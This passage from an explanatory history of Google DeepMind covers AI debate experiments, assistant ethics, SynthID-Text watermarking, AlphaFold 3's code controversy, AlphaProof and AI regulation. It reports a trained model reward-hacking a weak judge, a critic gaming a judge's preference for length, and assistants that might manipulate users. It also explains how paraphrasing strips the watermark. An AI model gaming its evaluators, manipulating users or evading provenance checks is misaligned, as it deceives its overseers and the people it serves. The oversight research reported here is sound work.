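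Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, with nobody to contradict it. Compared with direct answering, debate clearly helped only on the three tasks where the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, and even there the weakest judge gained nothing. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate. Where the judge and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than when answering alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

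The results were more encouraging when the strong model chose which side to argue. On text questions without a hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges in consultancy believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they caught its wrong choices much more often, but also rejected more of its right ones. Catching wrong choices matters in training because rewarding a persuasive mistake teaches the model to repeat it.

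Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judging was at fault, because developers train models to answer questions, and weighing two opposing arguments is a less familiar task. Shah and colleagues likewise thought that the arguments were quite good and the judging poor. The study also only prompted models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train them through debate.

Later experiments have addressed both points. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal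 added nothing measurable. Five pairings are few, but it makes sense that the critic needs to be better at spotting errors, since a judge has little to gain from a critic no better than itself.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published its own training experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a failure called reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

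The two-point gain is small, but the model also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters on tasks without an answer key, where developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot stop training at the best moment. The benefit depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit would also constrain an honest critic with a complicated objection.

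A later experiment with people gave some support to the suspicion about AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 participants on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The people had more room to improve because they started much lower, and 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. Still, the 2024 results with AI judges may have understated how much debate helps human judges.

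Shah and colleagues pointed out that even if amplified oversight worked perfectly, a model could still behave badly in situations unlike those in its training.

### The report on AI assistants

Debate is a way to get a correct judgment, but it leaves open whose interests an AI system should serve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which Iason Gabriel and colleagues published in April 2024 with help from the safety team, treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense. It might help a user harass someone, which harms society, or keep a lonely user talking because that earns the developer money. It might also manipulate the user to pursue a goal of its own. An assistant can therefore obey its user or its developer and still be misaligned. This account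 helps identify what has gone wrong, but it leaves the hardest part, deciding how much weight each party's interests deserve, to further argument and politics.

### SynthID-Text

A largely different group of Google DeepMind researchers worked on a more immediate problem, recognising text that a model has written. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, described SynthID-Text in *Nature* in October 2024. It hides a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. SynthID-Text changes only the draw, which it turns into a tournament:

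1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number, the seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. Without the key, the scores look random.
3. The software draws a set of candidates using the model's own probabilities. A tournament of three rounds needs eight, and a likely token may appear several times.
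4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The last one left becomes the next token.

Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and the tournament has one round. If the seed scores "large" 1 and "big" 0, "big" wins only when both candidates are "big", which happens 36% of the time. If the scores are reversed, "big" wins unless both candidates are "large", which gives it an 84% chance. If the scores are equal, its chance stays at 60%. All four combinations of scores are equally likely, so the average chance of "big" winning is exactly 60%. The watermark therefore need not make the writing worse, because the biases in individual choices cancel out over many seeds.

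To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the scores and averages them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5 and watermarked text somewhat more. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, so 200 tokens yield 6,000 scores. If those scores were independent, an average of 0.52 would be about three standard deviations above chance, which is strong evidence of a watermark. Over 50 tokens, the same average would be about one and a half standard deviations above chance, which ordinary text would reach about one time in 16. The watermark is therefore hard to detect in short texts. It is also hard to detect in answers that leave the model little choice of words, such as the name of a capital city.

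Google tested the watermark on live Gemini traffic, comparing users' ratings across nearly 20 million responses with and without it. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within what chance would produce. Google then turned the watermark on in the Gemini app. The test is good evidence that users do not notice a loss of quality, but it did not measure how well the watermark resists deliberate removal.

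The watermark is vulnerable to paraphrasing. Each seed depends on the previous four tokens, so replacing one token also changes the seeds for the next four. Someone who replaced every fifth token would leave no usable evidence. Ordinary rewording is less regular and may leave some stretches intact. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that paraphrasing by another language model weakens the watermark.

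*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested whether watermarks could serve as evidence in court. Paraphrasing removed the SynthID mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. The test used a third-party version of SynthID-Text that detected only 20% of watermarked texts before paraphrasing, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how well Google's own detector works on unedited text. The near-total loss after paraphrasing is stronger evidence, and it is consistent with how the seeds work. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival method, still treats SynthID-Text as the state of the art among comparable watermarks.

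The watermark works best on text that nobody has tried to disguise, such as an essay pasted straight from Gemini. The company running the model also has to switch it on, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma, can generate text without it.

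## AlphaFold 3, the Nobel Prize and public positions on AI risk

In May 2024, Google published a paper about AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules, but did not release the model's code or weights. In February, it had let anyone download the weights of Gemma. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company in London that has used DeepMind's biology research to design drugs since 2021.

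### From single proteins to mixtures of molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published with its code in 2021, predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. A later version predicts the combined shape of several proteins that fit together. Proteins also work with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules called ligands, which include many drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that takes a list of such molecules and predicts how all of them fit together.

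The model works in two stages. It first builds a table with an entry for every pair of parts, where a part is an amino acid, a unit of DNA or RNA, or a single atom of a ligand. Each entry is a list of 128 numbers that represent how the two parts relate. Some of the evidence for these relationships comes from similar proteins in other species, since two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch. AlphaFold 3 relies less on this evidence than AlphaFold 2 did.

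The second stage, diffusion, turns the table into atom positions with a method that image generators also use. In training, the researchers take a known structure with atom positions x and shift every atom at random:

x_noisy = x + σε

Here ε is a set of random numbers and σ sets the amount of noise. The network learns to predict the original positions. When σ is small, this mostly means getting the lengths and angles of chemical bonds right, and when σ is large, it means predicting the overall arrangement.

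To predict a new structure, the model starts with the atoms in random positions and removes the noise in many steps. Call the network's current prediction D(x). In simplified form, a step from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ is:

x′ = D(x) + (σ′/σ)(x − D(x))

Suppose an atom is 8 ångströms (Å) from the position the network predicts. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. If the step halves the noise, the atom moves to 4 Å from that position, and the network makes a new prediction from the improved arrangement. Moving the atoms all the way at once would give a poor structure, because the first prediction is a guess from pure noise.

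AlphaFold 2 described shapes in terms specific to amino acids, and its training needed penalties for chemically impossible results. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion to place atoms directly, so it can handle almost any molecule. But diffusion always produces a definite-looking structure, and early versions of the model produced false structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The team reduced this problem by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions, which show such stretches as long loose loops, to the training data.

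### Accuracy on drugs

The main test for drug-like molecules was PoseBusters, a set of 428 known structures, each of a protein with a ligand attached. A prediction counted as correct if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and true atom positions was less than 2 Å. For this test, Abramson and colleagues trained a separate version of the model on structures released by September 2019. The test structures all came out in 2021 or later, so the model could not have memorised them.

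AlphaFold 3 got 76% of its predictions right and the next best tool got 52%, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *I'm a bit skeptical of AlphaFold 3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* called this "50% more accurate", which is roughly the ratio of the two scores, though the difference is 24 percentage points. The result is still impressive, because traditional programs such as Vina had an unfair advantage. They started from the protein's shape measured experimentally with the ligand bound, which nobody has for a new drug.

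AlphaFold 3's success rate on a new drug project may be lower than 76%, because the PoseBusters proteins may closely resemble proteins in the training data. In 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a successor that it says doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on structures very different from the training data, as The Decoder reported in *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. If so, AlphaFold 3 had a lot of room for improvement on those structures. AlphaFold 3 also got the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of the PoseBusters predictions, and a molecule and its mirror image can act very differently in the body.

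AlphaFold 3 also predicts only static structures. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs bind to, is open when alone and closed when a drug is attached, but the model predicted the closed shape in both cases. It does not predict how strongly a drug binds, either. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, pointed out that a better structure does not make a drug more likely to pass toxicity tests or to avoid being broken down too quickly by the liver.

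### The missing code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with the statement "Code is not provided." Abramson and colleagues supplied pseudocode, a description of the algorithms that a programmer would have to turn into a working program. Everyone else could use a free website for non-commercial work. At launch it allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only ligands from a fixed list, so chemists could not try new drug molecules on it, which made the paper's most commercially interesting claim the hardest to check.

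Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it. He told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised version, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. He and nine others then wrote an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). They argued that reviewers and readers could not verify the results, that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that *Nature* was not enforcing its own rules on code. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought a paper with so little disclosure belonged on a company website. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

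*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors when it allows exceptions, including "the potential implications for biosecurity" (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). A model that predicts how molecules attach to human proteins could conceivably help someone design a toxin. But John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, reportedly told journalists that DeepMind and Isomorphic had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. If the developers believed that, biosecurity was a weak reason for withholding the code.

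The commercial reason is more convincing. DeepMind had said that a website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests, according to *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* story reposted by Human Progress. Isomorphic was already using the model with pharmaceutical companies, and all but three of the paper's authors declared a commercial interest in the work.

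*Nature* also argued in an editorial that journals should work with private companies because these companies fund most of the world's research and seldom publish it. The argument has some merit, since a paper with pseudocode is more useful than a trade secret. But it doesn't explain why academics should have to meet a stricter standard. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University who began rebuilding the model from the pseudocode, raised this objection.

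After the letter had gathered its first 500 signatures, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It kept the promise on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to apply. Approval took two or three days, according to Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024). The released code was the inference code, which runs the model, according to Abramson and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024). Researchers could now check the paper's claims, but Isomorphic's competitors still could not use the model to develop drugs.

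### Open rivals

Those competitors now have alternatives. Several groups have built models based on the published design, including Chai-1, Boltz-1 and its successor Boltz-2, and OpenFold3, which came from a consortium that AlQuraishi helped to found. In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released Protenix-v1 under a licence that allows commercial use. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that Protenix-v1 is the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across varied tests while matching its training-data cut-off, model size and computing budget.

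Independent comparisons disagree, partly because they test different models on different molecules. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* (2026) found AlphaFold 3 generally better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors attach to their targets. *AI‐Based Prediction of PROTAC‐ and Molecular Glue‐Mediated Ternary Complexes* (2026) found Boltz-2 slightly better on drugs that work by bringing two proteins together. The open models seem weakest on antibodies, which the OpenFold Consortium made a priority for 2026. However, a May 2026 review, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, reports that Boltz-2 beats AlphaFold 3 on antibodies too.

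The differences are small enough that, for many purposes, a company that can't use AlphaFold 3 loses little by using an open model. Boltz-2 also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds, which AlphaFold 3 cannot do. The protesters were right that rebuilding the model would take months, and the pseudocode was detailed enough for others to do it. Withholding the code gave Isomorphic a head start, but its important advantage now is the newer system it has kept private.

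### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

On 25 July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof avoids the weak point of the laboratory's debate experiments, which was that judges could be fooled, because a program called Lean checks its work. In Lean, a mathematical statement and its proof are both computer code, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it.

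A Lean proof starts with a goal, the statement to prove. Each command, called a tactic, either proves the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. For example, to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², an induction tactic would split the goal into proving the first case and proving that if the statement holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Finding a proof is difficult because many tactics are possible at each step and most don't lead to a proof.

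AlphaProof has a network that suggests promising tactics and estimates how much work a goal still needs. A search program uses both to choose which branches to explore. When a branch has no goals left, Lean has checked a complete proof, and AlphaProof trains its network to favour the tactics that led there. The improved network then finds harder proofs, which are used to train it further. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system, learned chess and Go in much the same way.

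This takes far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Gemini translated ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million Lean statements (Nature Asia, 2025). Not every translation had to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still useful for practice. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the full method in *Nature* sixteen months after the contest.

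In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model built on Gemini suggests additions to a figure, such as an extra point or line, and a program uses the rules of geometry to deduce everything that follows.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Each solution earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. One of the algebra problems was the hardest in the contest, and only five contestants solved it. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

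The silver-medal comparison needs two qualifications. People translated the six problems into formal language by hand, because a translation error would have given the systems the wrong problem. Contestants also get two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. For the hardest problems, it generated variants and trained on them before returning to the original. The extra time makes the result a poor guide to how the system would have placed as a contestant, but it doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

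By late 2026, AI had moved well beyond school contests to solving long-open research problems in mathematics. Many of the new proofs come with code that a computer can check, as Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs.

### The Nobel Prize

On 9 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design". Hassabis and Jumper each received a quarter "for protein structure prediction", according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*. Baker works in the opposite direction to them, starting with a useful shape and looking for a chain of amino acids that will fold into it. This has produced proteins that do not exist in nature.

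Hassabis and Jumper received the prize for AlphaFold 2, not for AlphaFold 3, which came out that year. Chemists had tried for about 50 years to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 nearly matched the accuracy of laboratory methods in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Researchers have since used it to predict the shapes of almost all the 200 million known proteins, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024).

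AlphaFold 3 had been out for five months when the Academy announced the prize, but DeepMind did not release its code until a month later. The letter to *Nature* had praised AlphaFold 2 because its code was open and others had built on it. Some of the influence that the Academy rewarded therefore came from an open way of publishing that DeepMind had since given up.

### Hassabis on risk, and Google on regulation

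Hassabis had warned about AI well before the prize. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October he told the Guardian that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and suggested starting with an international scientific panel like the one on climate. At a press conference in Stockholm on 7 December 2024, three days before he received the prize, he said that regulating AI was very important, but that it was hard to get the rules right when the technology moved so fast.

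In 2024, Google itself was more supportive of voluntary commitments than of legislation. On 21 May, at a summit in Seoul, it was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Google had published its Frontier Safety Framework four days earlier. The Seoul commitments are firmer than that framework, which mostly stated aims, but no government can enforce them.

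Google also worked with the new government institutes for testing AI. It said the UK's AI Safety Institute had access to some of its most capable models, and in February 2024 it joined the American institute's consortium of more than 200 organisations. In August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not with Google, to test their new models before and after release.

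California's Senate Bill 1047 would have turned some of this into law. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train or used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and report the results to the state. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

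Google wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The bill's opponents argued that the cost of compliance would hurt start-ups and that developers would stop releasing open models because they feared being blamed for other people's misuse. Two trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), asked the governor to veto the bill. They preferred that the federal institute set standards, because they believed the science of measuring AI safety was still at an early stage. Google declined to comment on the protections for employees.

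Supporters answered that the $100 million threshold would exempt the vast majority of start-ups. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, recalled that technology companies had threatened to leave California over its 2018 privacy law and then stayed. He also argued that promises were not enough, because nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or what profit pressure they will face. Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, supported the bill, and some Google DeepMind employees signed a letter urging the governor to approve it.

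The opponents' best argument was about open models, since a developer cannot take back a release like Gemma. The argument about cost is weak for a company as large as Google, which was already testing its models for much the same dangers. The bill would have made such testing a legal duty, with liability for failing to do it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, ten days before the chemistry prize, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

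A company can oppose one state bill and still want good regulation, and Hassabis had always stressed international rules. But in practice, a company ends up regulating itself if it asks for the right rules while opposing the ones actually proposed.

In September 2026 Hassabis went further than he had in Stockholm and backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also backed it, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Competitive self-interest doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported a slowdown, since they were ahead and had the most to lose. It could explain Hassabis's support, because Google was struggling to keep up. By then Hassabis was also handing over the daily running of Google DeepMind, so his support is weaker evidence of what Google would accept than it would have been in 2024.
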